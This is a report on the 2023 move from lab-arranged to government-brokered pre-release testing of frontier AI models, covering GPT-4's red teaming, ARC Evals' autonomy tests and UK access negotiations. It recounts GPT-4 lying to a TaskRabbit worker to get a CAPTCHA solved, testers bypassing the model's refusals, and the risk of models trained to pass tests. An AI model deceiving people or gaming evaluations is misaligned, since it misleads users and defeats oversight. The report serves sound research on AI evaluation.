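# From lab-arranged to government-brokered testing of AI models before release: the 2023 shift

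## What is pre-deployment testing, and what changed in 2023?

In January 2023, a company that built an advanced AI model decided for itself whether outsiders should examine the model before release. By 2 November, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union had claimed a role in that decision at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Most of the steps in between were voluntary promises, and no government gained the power to stop a release.

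Pre-deployment testing means testing a frontier AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before it is released to customers or the public. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability of their time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. Only a few companies, known as labs, build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. Labs do much of this testing themselves, and the dispute in 2023 was about testing by outsiders. The UK government set up a Taskforce on frontier models that April, although the department that housed it still employed only one frontier AI researcher in June. By September the Taskforce had recruited a small research team, and the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023) argued that without a neutral tester,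 companies would be "marking their own homework".

### What testers look for

The UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) took over from the Taskforce in November 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Soon after its launch, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described what its staff would test. They assess misuse by testing whether a model makes it easier for someone to make a chemical or biological weapon or attack computer systems. They assess autonomy by testing what a model can do when it acts online with little supervision, including whether it can copy itself, deceive people or create a more capable model. They also try to break the safeguards and study effects on society, such as biased career advice.

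Governments did not invent this list. In an update for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI wrote that outside testers had examined GPT-4 before release for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber risk, risks from tool use, and self-replication. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out the promises US companies made that July, covers nearly the same ground, as does the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The published lists suggest that labs and governments agreed fairly early on what to test, though who should do the testing was harder to settle.

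An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually with a score. The quickest kind to run is a set of questions. UK AISI researchers put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. A second model can grade the answers against an expert's marking scheme, but answering questions about microbes does not test the practical skill of growing them. Agent evaluations test actions more directly. Testers give the model tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. Uplift studies give the most direct evidence about misuse, but they are slow and hard to design, and UK AISI does not consider them practical for every area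 of concern.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model behave harmfully, in order to find its weaknesses. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, defines it somewhat more broadly as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (Federal Register, 2023). Experts in a field such as virology or computer security probe the model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two ways to do this. Testers may work through the known steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. Experts notice things that a question set misses. But their time is expensive and they usually try each scenario only once, so a red-team finding is weak evidence of how often the model behaves that way.

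No combination of these methods can certify a model as safe, and UK AISI does not claim otherwise. Testers can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability by watching it complete a task, but they can't rule the ability out when the model fails, because a more patient or better-funded attacker might find a prompt, tool or form of extra training that they missed.

### Why the timing matters

A lab that learns of a dangerous ability before release can delay the release, add safeguards or keep the model in-house. After release, it can still patch the safeguards or withdraw the service, but it cannot take back copies of a model it has published for download. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add a technical reason for testing before release. Outside testers who wait for the commercial version face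 filters that hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests that may leave them with too few answers for reliable statistics.

The length of the testing window also matters, since access one day before release would meet the definition of pre-deployment testing but be nearly useless. In UK AISI's tiers of testing, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks once staff have checked and written up the results. Tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and full expert red teaming or an uplift study can take several weeks. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of two 2025 Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week, which is enough for the automated tests but not for the deep ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign, calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

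A longer testing window has a drawback besides delay, because labs keep changing a model until shortly before release. Testers who start a month early may examine a version that differs from the released one. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, though it concedes that nobody has settled how similar the two models must be.

Models tested before release still need testing afterwards. A lab may connect a released model to web search or other software, and users may discover new ways around its safeguards. Either can change what the model does without a new release.

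### Forms of access, from shallow to deep

How much a tester can learn depends on what the lab lets the tester do with the model. Researchers often call access black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of the model's inner workings the tester can see, but describing the actual arrangements is clearer.

The shallowest level of access is the one a customer has. The tester types prompts into a chat window, or sends them through an API (a connection to the lab's computers), and reads the replies. This is enough to find some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards, and to see what an ordinary user could obtain. But if the model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to give a useful answer or whether training and filters are preventing it. Some labs also show testers the model's chain of thought, the working text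 it produces before its answer, which can help to tell a refusal from an inability. Testers can also try only a small fraction of the prompts that users might think of.

API access with the safeguards removed resolves most of that ambiguity. The lab supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and turns off the filters on prompts and answers. Testers can then measure the model's ability directly. If they also run the same prompts on the customer version, they can see how much of that ability the safeguards block. A lab deciding on release needs both measurements, because the risk from a dangerous ability depends on how strong the safeguards are.

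Testers with deeper access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. This can bring out abilities that prompting alone does not, so it gives a better estimate of the most a determined user could get from the model. It matters especially when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves. Charnock and colleagues place the right to see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word, at about the same depth of access. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries, a thousand samples would probably miss it, but the log-probabilities could reveal it directly.

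The deepest level of access is to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With these, a tester can watch the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt, alter that activity midway, and calculate which small changes would make a given output more likely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this allows stronger attacks and a fuller interpretation of the system than queries do. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods helped to uncover dangerous abilities that testing by prompt had missed. But a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the lab. Labs can reduce this risk by inviting testers on site, or by letting them run these methods through an interface while the weights stay on the lab's servers.

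Drawing on its first year, UK AISI asked for the helpful-only model alongside the release version, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through an API. It also asked for regular talks with the lab's technical staff and for the lab's own test results. It did not ask for the weights. Outsiders often get less. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access is still frequently limited to API queries and still depends on the developer's discretion.

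Researchers also classify types of access differently. Charnock and colleagues class a helpful-only model as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it as "outside-the-box", together with training data and internal documents. When the Taskforce wrote in September 2023 that labs had promised it "deep model access", the phrase could have meant almost any kind of access described above beyond a chat window. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues sensibly conclude that nobody can interpret a test result without knowing what access the testers had.

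### Who obtains access, who tests, who sees the results, who decides

Any outside test involves four roles: obtaining access from the lab, running the tests, seeing the results, and deciding whether to release the model. Different people can hold these roles, and one can change without affecting the others. The table uses these roles to distinguish three kinds of testing.

| | Who obtains access | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who decides on release |
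|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-arranged | Outsiders whom the lab invites | The same outsiders, on the lab's terms | The lab, and others as far as it permits | The lab |
| Government-brokered | A government, by agreement with the lab | Government staff, or partners whom the government picks | The government and the lab; the public sees what they publish | The lab |
| Legally required | Whoever the law entitles to it | A public body, or testers whom it approves | The authority that the law names | The lab, unless the law lets an authority intervene |

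A non-profit team then called ARC Evals, now METR, took part in the lab-arranged tests of GPT-4. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the team calls its work on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude informal pilots or research collaborations. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody formally expected its findings to inform the release decision.

Six months after GPT-4 came out, the UK Taskforce named ARC Evals as one of its partners, so the same specialists could test for a lab in spring and for a government in autumn. Government-brokered testing differs from lab-arranged testing in who negotiates the access and chooses the testers, but the testers' skill and methods may be the same. Labs still decide whether to release their models. UK AISI has described itself as "not a regulator" and has said it is not responsible for what labs release after its tests.

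Legal duties vary in strength, and a weaker one is easily mistaken for a requirement to test. Executive Order 14110 obliged developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the US government. This changed who saw the results, but not access to the models, who tested them or their release. Executive Order 14409, of 2026, concerns government review of models, but developers may decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do so. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would go further. It would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).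 A developer could still release a model between two assessments.

### The events of 2023

The events below changed who could get access to models before release, who might test them and who would see the results, but labs still decided whether to release their models.

- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4 after outside tests, some of which are the subject of METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), dated three days later.
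- 24 May: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who agreed to work with the new Taskforce, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).
- 12 June: Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced that the three labs would give "early or priority access to models" for research and safety.
- 21 July: Seven US companies promised internal and external testing before release, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
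- 7 September: The UK team, until then the Foundation Model Taskforce, took the name Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report.
- 30 October: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with its duty to report red-team results.
- 2 November: At Bletchley Park, governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outside tests take place, in the words of the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

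## How did labs arrange outside tests, and what did this leave unresolved?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in the model. It described their work in a system card, a document setting out a model's risks and safeguards, which it appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC Evals, the non-profit team that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, published its own longer study later that year. The two accounts describe in fair detail how a lab arranged outside tests before governments took part.

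### The experts OpenAI recruited

OpenAI began recruiting the month training ended. It approached researchers and industry professionals, mainly in 13 fields, including fairness, law, healthcare, cybersecurity, chemistry, and biological and nuclear risk. It chose the fields partly because earlier models had shown risks in them and partly because users were interested in them, and it chose the people for their research or work experience. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers tended to have a lot of higher education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

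The experts tested several versions of the model. One, which OpenAI called GPT-4-early, was trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards, which made it similar to the helpful-only model that UK AISI would later ask for. Others had safeguards that OpenAI was still developing. The experts also tried the base model, which was trained only to predict text, but had trouble getting revealing results from it. OpenAI first guessed where the worst risks lay, revised that guess as results came in, and ran more rounds of testing as it added safeguards.

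For the tests on weapons, experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI judged that the answers would be most useful to people without scientific training. But the experts could not get the model to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. The hours saved are only a rough indication, because the system card does not give the number of questions or participants.

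Some outside specialists found things that a fixed set of questions would have missed. One tester linked GPT-4 to a search tool for scientific papers, a planner for chemical synthesis and a check against a commercial catalogue, used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and then tried to buy one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, yet the package arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not tell whether this was a mistake. The drug was a harmless starting point, but the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. Cybersecurity experts under contract to OpenAI found less to worry about. GPT-4 could explain flaws in short programs and draft realistic phishing emails, but was poor at turning the flaws into working attacks.

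OpenAI used the experts' findings to train the model to refuse more of the dangerous requests and to help decide which automated tests to build. The outside testers therefore influenced GPT-4, but OpenAI decided how much, and OpenAI said that many risks remained.

### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

ARC Evals examined the more speculative danger that a future model might be able to earn money, rent computing power and run copies of itself without human help, which the team calls autonomous replication and adaptation. The maximum harm from such a system would be hard to estimate, because thousands of copies might run for years outside human control.

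The team tested GPT-4 by connecting it to a scaffold, a simple program that carried out the commands the model wrote. The scaffold also let the model reason in writing before each step and pass subtasks to copies of itself. The team wanted to know whether this system could make more money, copy itself and become harder to shut down if it ran on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language model service. The test tasks included phishing a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for small jobs.

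In the TaskRabbit test, GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. ARC Evals later remarked that the story drew more attention than it had anticipated. The test showed that GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie when a task called for one, but it did not measure how often the model would do so.

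ARC Evals found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. However, it could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC Evals would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge these abilities in the released model, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

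ARC Evals later tested the released version of GPT-4. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave 12 tasks to four agents, each combining a model with a scaffold. Two agents used the released GPT-4, one used the pre-release version and one used Anthropic's Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a whole phishing attack. Each agent tried each task once, and together they succeeded in nine of 48 attempts. All four found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. None completed any of the other eight tasks.

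In the phishing attack, for example, an agent using the released GPT-4 took more than a hundred actions but failed to obtain the Harvard login details of a student who had agreed to take part. It researched someone else with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the login page, and then got stuck on a web-hosting site, repeatedly clicking the wrong element. It also refused parts of the task ten times, in about 6% of its actions. A team member replaced these refusals with sentences such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", which was usually enough to get the model to continue. Testers with a helpful-only model would rarely need to do this.

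Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, and that casual users of these models were highly unlikely to come close without fine-tuning. The result is now out of date, and even in 2023 the team did not expect it to hold for long, because a better scaffold, fine-tuning or a larger model might change the outcome. The team also made only one attempt per task, with the randomness in the model's replies turned off, which is weak evidence that a more persistent tester would have failed.

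### The work with Anthropic

ARC Evals also tested Claude before its wider release, according to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper has authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and research institutes.

Claude did no better than GPT-4 on the harder tasks in the later study. In one task, the agent had to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a failure. It guessed the wrong location for the scaffold, then tested its script with a command that would have shut the scaffold down if the real one had been running on that machine. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude and GPT-4 on the same day, so one small non-profit was testing rival products for the same danger at about the same time.

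### What the GPT-4 tests left open

OpenAI chose the testers and acknowledged some bias in its selection. Nothing in the published record suggests that it kept out critics, but dangers may go untested if the lab doesn't think to invite experts in the relevant field. This problem predated GPT-4. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* pointed out that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3, an earlier model, to permit. The paper suggested that a neutral third party make such decisions, and that governments could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them.

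OpenAI could also in principle have recorded each task and reply in the tests, because ARC Evals' agents sent every prompt through the company's API. That possibility makes a good result less convincing. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a developer might train a model to pass particular tests, by accident or on purpose, and compared the deliberate case to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They suggested that testers keep some tests private. That is difficult when the tests run on the developer's own computers, unless the developer agrees not to look or not to keep records.

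The same control let OpenAI limit what testers tried. The most important limit was a ban on fine-tuning, because ARC Evals thought fine-tuning could produce much more capable agents, even if the extra training was unrelated to replication. ARC Evals could therefore test only what GPT-4 could do with prompting and scaffolding.

OpenAI controlled how much of the seven months between GPT-4's training and release outside testers had, and its account of ARC Evals' work in the system card gives no dates. OpenAI also asked forecasters with good track records how its release plans might affect competition among AI developers. They predicted that a further six months' delay would reduce the pressure to race, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. The forecast was about competition rather than the model's safety, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to go ahead, but it was free to disregard the advice.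 Shevlane and colleagues proposed that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing before release, including the time that outside testers get.

Before release, ARC Evals tested an earlier version of GPT-4 than the one the public received. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, which left almost no time for outsiders to examine it. When ARC Evals later compared the two versions, the released one completed three more of the 12 tasks. OpenAI had trained it to be more helpful and less harmful, not to make it better at replicating itself. The comparison is rough because each task was attempted only once and the early version's scaffold had to fit within about 6,000 words of text. Still, a reassuring test of an early version can understate the released model's abilities, even when the lab has spent the intervening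 time on safety.

Under the non-disclosure agreement, ARC Evals' results on GPT-4 first became public in OpenAI's own document. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "cherry picked" the document's examples to illustrate particular concerns. This selection probably made the model look more alarming, but a lab with the same freedom could choose reassuring examples. Testers may also have good reasons to withhold results. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a published result might draw attention to a new kind of weapon, and that the techniques testers use to bring out a dangerous ability could help someone misuse a similar model. Someone therefore has to decide what stays secret, and a company about to sell the model has an interest in that decision.

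Nobody had to act on the results. ARC Evals found no ability to replicate, so the arrangement was never tested by a report of serious danger shortly before a launch that the lab had promised to its customers. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to make firm promises about release dates, so that they could still delay. They also wanted regulators to make clear that companies should not release models that pose extreme risks.

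Judging some answers about weapons requires classified information, a problem that wider recruitment would not have solved. A civilian expert can check OpenAI's main finding, that GPT-4 made public but obscure information easier to collect. But an expert without a security clearance can't tell whether an answer about a nuclear weapon matches a secret government design. Someone with the clearance could recognise the match but couldn't explain it to the lab's staff or describe it in a system card. A lab can therefore do this part of the testing only with a government's help.

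The tests also did not allow a fair comparison between labs. Kinniment and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude the same 12 tasks, but the Claude agent had an experimental scaffold, a differently worded prompt, a different web browsing tool and room for much more text. Google DeepMind was meanwhile developing its own manipulation tests, such as a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. In spring 2023, a minister could not have learned from this work which lab's model was the most dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues also saw a risk in comparing results, because a lab that learned it was falling behind a rival might cut back on safety to catch up. A tester that examined every lab's models and kept the details confidential would reduce that risk.

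### Were the labs' reasons for keeping control good ones?

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, attribute the closed release of frontier models to commercial concerns and growing worry about misuse. Labs could also cite the time outside tests take and the shortage of people able to run them. These reasons justify some of the restrictions on GPT-4's testers much better than others.

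Security is a good reason for a lab to keep a model's weights on its own computers, but a weaker reason to refuse fine-tuning, which the lab can offer through an API without handing over the weights. A model deliberately trained to be dangerous is a hazard even as a research tool, and Shevlane and colleagues take this hazard seriously. A lab could respond by setting strict conditions for any tester on how to fine-tune the model and store the result, instead of refusing fine-tuning. Bucknall and Trager recommend a middle course called structured access, in which outside researchers get the least access sufficient for their work. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has since brought together experts from labs, testing organisations and the security field for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a project that treats the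 security risks of outside testing as something labs and testers can reduce.

Commercial secrecy is also a concern before release, because a leak could reveal to rivals what a new product can do and prompt them to rush out their own. The usual remedy is a confidentiality agreement like the one ARC Evals signed. Such an agreement would bind the tester equally well whether a government or OpenAI made the choice, so secrecy can justify limits on early publication but is a weak reason for letting the lab choose its tester.

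Speed looks like a weak reason for not giving testers the final version of GPT-4. OpenAI had a nearly finished model for months, and repeating the most important tests on the final version might have added days or a couple of weeks to a seven-month schedule. Every extra week of testing does delay a model's benefits, and OpenAI presented its launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from how people use the model. Speed is a stronger reason for a lab that changes its model until the last moment and releases several models a year.

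The shortage of expertise was probably the labs' best argument in early 2023 for arranging outside tests themselves. Shevlane and colleagues held that nothing could replace a developer's own tests, because its staff know how they built the model and have deeper access than an API allows. They also described the supply of outside auditors as under-developed. The GPT-4 tests support this to some extent, since experts in other fields struggled with the base model and ARC Evals was still working out its methods. Any outside tester would have needed a lot of help from the lab. But a lab can give that help without choosing the tester or controlling what the tester publishes. The labs also partly caused the shortage, because outsiders have little chance to learn how to test models they can't access.

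### What experts wanted by May 2023

Researchers had already been discussing alternatives. In August 2022, the month OpenAI began to recruit its testers, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) presented *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on designing a third-party audit system for AI, at a conference in Oxford. By the following spring, outside audits had wide support among specialists. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Fifty-one responded, and 98% of those who answered agreed that labs should have third parties audit their models. Agreement was just as high for tests of dangerous capabilities and for red teaming.

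The 98% agreement is less decisive than it looks. About half of the respondents worked at labs, and the researchers chose whom to invite, probably favouring people they already knew of. More importantly, the statements were abstract, which Schuett and colleagues suspected had raised agreement. The term "third party" doesn't specify who hires the auditor or on what terms. OpenAI had itself brought in ARC Evals, so a lab employee could endorse third-party audits without wanting to change any of the arrangements for GPT-4.

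Support fell when the statements became more specific or involved the state. On a scale from -2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), third-party audits scored 1.8 on average. A proposal to pause development after finding dangerous capabilities scored 1.6, with lab staff at 1.4 and everyone else at 1.9. Notifying an appropriate state actor before releasing a powerful model scored only 0.9, among the five lowest of the 50 statements. Academics gave it 1.5 and lab staff 0.5. The groups were too small for the differences between them to be statistically significant, and the survey did not ask people for their reasons. Some may have doubted that any government office could use the information, and the statement did not specify which office the labs should notify.

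The survey closed on 8 May 2023, five weeks before Sunak announced the three labs' promise to the UK government.

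## What did three labs promise the UK in June 2023, and what access did it get?

On 24 May 2023, Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. The fullest account of the meeting and what followed is TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies partly on unnamed sources. According to TIME, the talk began politely with AI's benefits for the British economy, and Sunak then surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He invited them to a summit on AI safety that autumn and got each of them to agree that the new Taskforce could test their latest models before release.

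The joint statement that the UK Government published the same day contains no promise of access. It records that the group discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and that the three CEOs would work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, as the Taskforce was called until September. Much of that work was to be about improving public services. The CEOs may have agreed at the meeting to give access, before anyone was ready to announce it, or officials may have secured the promise over the following weeks.

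TIME's sources said that Sunak asked the CEOs at the meeting why they had signed a declaration comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But according to MeriTalk's *Leading AI Experts Warn on Risk of Extinction*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released that declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The CEOs may have signed it before publication and Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or the sources, speaking long afterwards, may have confused the order of events. Any mistake here matters little in itself, because the official statement confirms that the group discussed existential threats. But TIME's account of the later negotiations also depends on what people remembered or chose to tell, and no official record of those talks is public.

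### The wording of the pledge

Sunak announced the agreement in his speech at London Tech Week on 12 June. He said that the three labs had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", and that this would help to build better evaluations and to understand the opportunities and risks of the systems. Officials had negotiated the wording with the labs but had not settled the technical details.

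The promise of "early or priority" access let the labs choose which to give. Early access would presumably come before public release, though Sunak did not say how long before. Priority access could mean only that the UK was served before other customers once a model was on sale. Taken literally, the promise did not require the labs to show the UK any unreleased model.

The word "models" is just as vague. Sunak did not say "new", "all" or "most capable", and he did not specify which version of a model the labs would provide. Some reporters added details he had not given. Hersey (2023), in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models*, wrote that the labs would share early versions of new models. That promise would have been more definite but in one respect worse, because an early version may be less capable than the one the public gets. The labs also did not promise a version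 with the safeguards removed.

The phrase "for research and safety purposes" limits what the recipient may do with the access but does not require the lab to act on the findings. A lab could release a model the day after receiving a worrying report without breaking its pledge. Sunak named no penalty for a lab that gave no access, and he did not say who would receive the access. Tech Monitor understood the pledge as access for UK researchers, including academic institutions, while The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) took the recipient to be the government.

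Tech Monitor asked all three labs how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating. A week after the speech, The Next Web wrote that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share. It also warned that, without a legal framework, the labs could use the partnership to influence how the government approached the safety of their products.

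Even a better-drafted promise of early access would have left the government little time to prepare for a model if it first saw that model when it was finished. Mulani and Whittlestone pointed this out in the week of the speech, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. After interviewing policy researchers, officials and lab staff, they proposed that labs also send the government written reports, ideally at least a month before training began and again a month before release. The reports would cover the lab's own evaluations and the computing power used in training. Officials could not learn the computing power by using the model, and in 2023 they lacked the expertise to repeat some of the evaluations. Mulani and Whittlestone warned that a lab required to report bad results might stop looking for them, so they suggested assurances about how the government would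 use the information, and possibly some protection from liability. Sunak's pledge included no such reports, although OpenAI later agreed to develop a programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI.

### The request for the weights

After the speech, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the labs had agreed to. TIME describes several possibilities. The labs might hand over their models' weights, which would allow a much closer examination than typing in questions. They might let the government run the models on its own hardware, which would be secure enough for tests involving nuclear secrets or details of biological weapons. Or they might provide only a connection to the labs' computers, where lab staff could watch the tests.

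The government asked for the weights, and relations with the labs became strained. The labs refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft. They also worried that if one government obtained the weights, many others could demand them, including undemocratic ones.

Of these reasons, the risk of setting a precedent was the hardest for British officials to answer. They could have offered to guard their copy of the weights as carefully as the labs did, or to study the weights on the labs' premises, but they could not stop another government from asking for the weights too. Having agreed to Britain's request, the labs would have found the next one harder to refuse.

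Officials withdrew the request once it became clear that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They conceded privately that asking had been a mistake. They also thought staying on good terms with the labs was more important than winning the argument, because the labs could respond to pressure by refusing all access.

The officials were mostly right about what their tests required. Question sets, red teaming and agent tasks work best on a helpful-only model, but they do not need the weights. Looking for dangers inside the model itself does. A government has little reason to hire specialists in the inner workings of frontier models if it has no such models for them to study, and without the specialists it has a weak case for asking for the weights. In January 2025, TIME reported that UK AISI still lacked the staff, equipment and access to examine weights for dangers.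 Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said it would ask again, "more intensely", if it came to need the weights.

It is less clear when the officials gave way. TIME's account suggests they did so within weeks of the June speech. Yet on 29 September, Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) summarised a *Financial Times* report that officials were still negotiating with companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to examine the internal operations of their models. The companies were reluctant because this could reveal proprietary information or make them targets for cyberattacks. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, which drew on the same report, said no AI company had yet opened its inner workings to a government. The officials may have given up on taking the weights away but still hoped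 to inspect them under supervision, or they may have given way later than TIME implies. In either case, more than three months after Sunak announced the access, the two sides had not agreed how deep it would go.

### Logs, names and secrets

Because the models stayed on the labs' computers, the labs could watch the government's tests. Some researchers worried that a company could use what it saw to make a model hide unsafe behaviour and pass the tests. ARC Evals had faced the same problem with GPT-4 but, as a small non-profit, had little power to object. The UK government, by contrast, asked for assurances.

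TIME describes a compromise in which the labs would not keep logs of the UK's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would not enter classified information into the models. TIME does not date the agreement and describes it as covering UK AISI's tests, so the parties may not have settled it until after the institute replaced the Taskforce in November.

A log of the tests would be valuable to a lab because it would show which attacks the government feared most and which prompts came closest to getting round the safeguards. The testers' names could reveal some of the same information. A lab that knows a tester is a virologist or works for an intelligence agency can guess the subject of the test and perhaps what the government already suspects.

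The testers had to take much of this on trust, because a lab's computers must process a prompt to answer it, and the testers could not see whether a copy remained. TIME mentions no inspection or technical barrier that would let the government check. The ban on classified input therefore also protected the government, which would have been reckless to send state secrets to a company whose record-keeping it could not verify.

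Labs use logs to notice when someone is misusing a model and to reproduce dangerous answers so they can fix them. Without logs, a lab would learn of a problem only if the testers kept careful notes and decided to share them.

The ban also leaves one way to use secret knowledge. A tester with a security clearance can ask an unclassified question and silently compare the answer with what the government knows. Civilian experts testing GPT-4 could not do this. But if the answer matches, sensitive information has appeared on a company's computer, and the tester cannot ask a precise follow-up question without confirming that the information is correct.

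### Testing with a harmless virus

Irving told TIME that the institute tests models for dangerous knowledge without typing that knowledge in. For example, testers ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. If the model can design advanced experiments or give detailed advice for the harmless virus, he argued, it can do the same for the dangerous one.

To test whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work on a dangerous virus, testers can use a proxy, a harmless virus that scientists handle with similar methods. They ask the model to plan an experiment with the harmless virus, then describe a step that has gone wrong and ask for the likely cause. An expert marks the answers. If the model does well, the testers infer that it could give similar help with the dangerous virus, because planning an experiment and working out why it failed are general skills. Besides secrecy,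 a proxy has the advantage that a model that refuses to discuss a dangerous pathogen will often answer freely about a harmless one, so testers can learn something about its ability even when the safeguards are on.

The inference is weaker where the dangerous virus differs from the harmless one. If making a weapon involves a step that has no equivalent in ordinary research, an experiment with a harmless virus will not show whether the model can help with that step. The model may also know more about one virus than the other. If a lab removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data, testing with the harmless virus would make the model look more dangerous than it is. If scientists have written far more about the dangerous virus, a poor score on the harmless task would be falsely reassuring. Irving infers success on the dangerous task from success on the harmless one, but failure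 on the harmless task does not imply failure on the dangerous one.

Testers also learn almost nothing about safeguards from a proxy, because a question about a harmless virus should not trigger them. They have to test the safeguards separately, with requests that are plainly dangerous but contain no secrets.

The government could check how good a proxy is by putting both sets of questions to several models and seeing whether the scores rise and fall together. For classified questions, it would need capable models on its own secure computers. It could use publicly downloadable models, but the result might not hold for the most advanced systems, whose weights the labs had refused to hand over. The problem is probably worse for nuclear weapons, because so much of the important knowledge is secret that a harmless equivalent may be hard to find.

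### How deep was "deep model access"?

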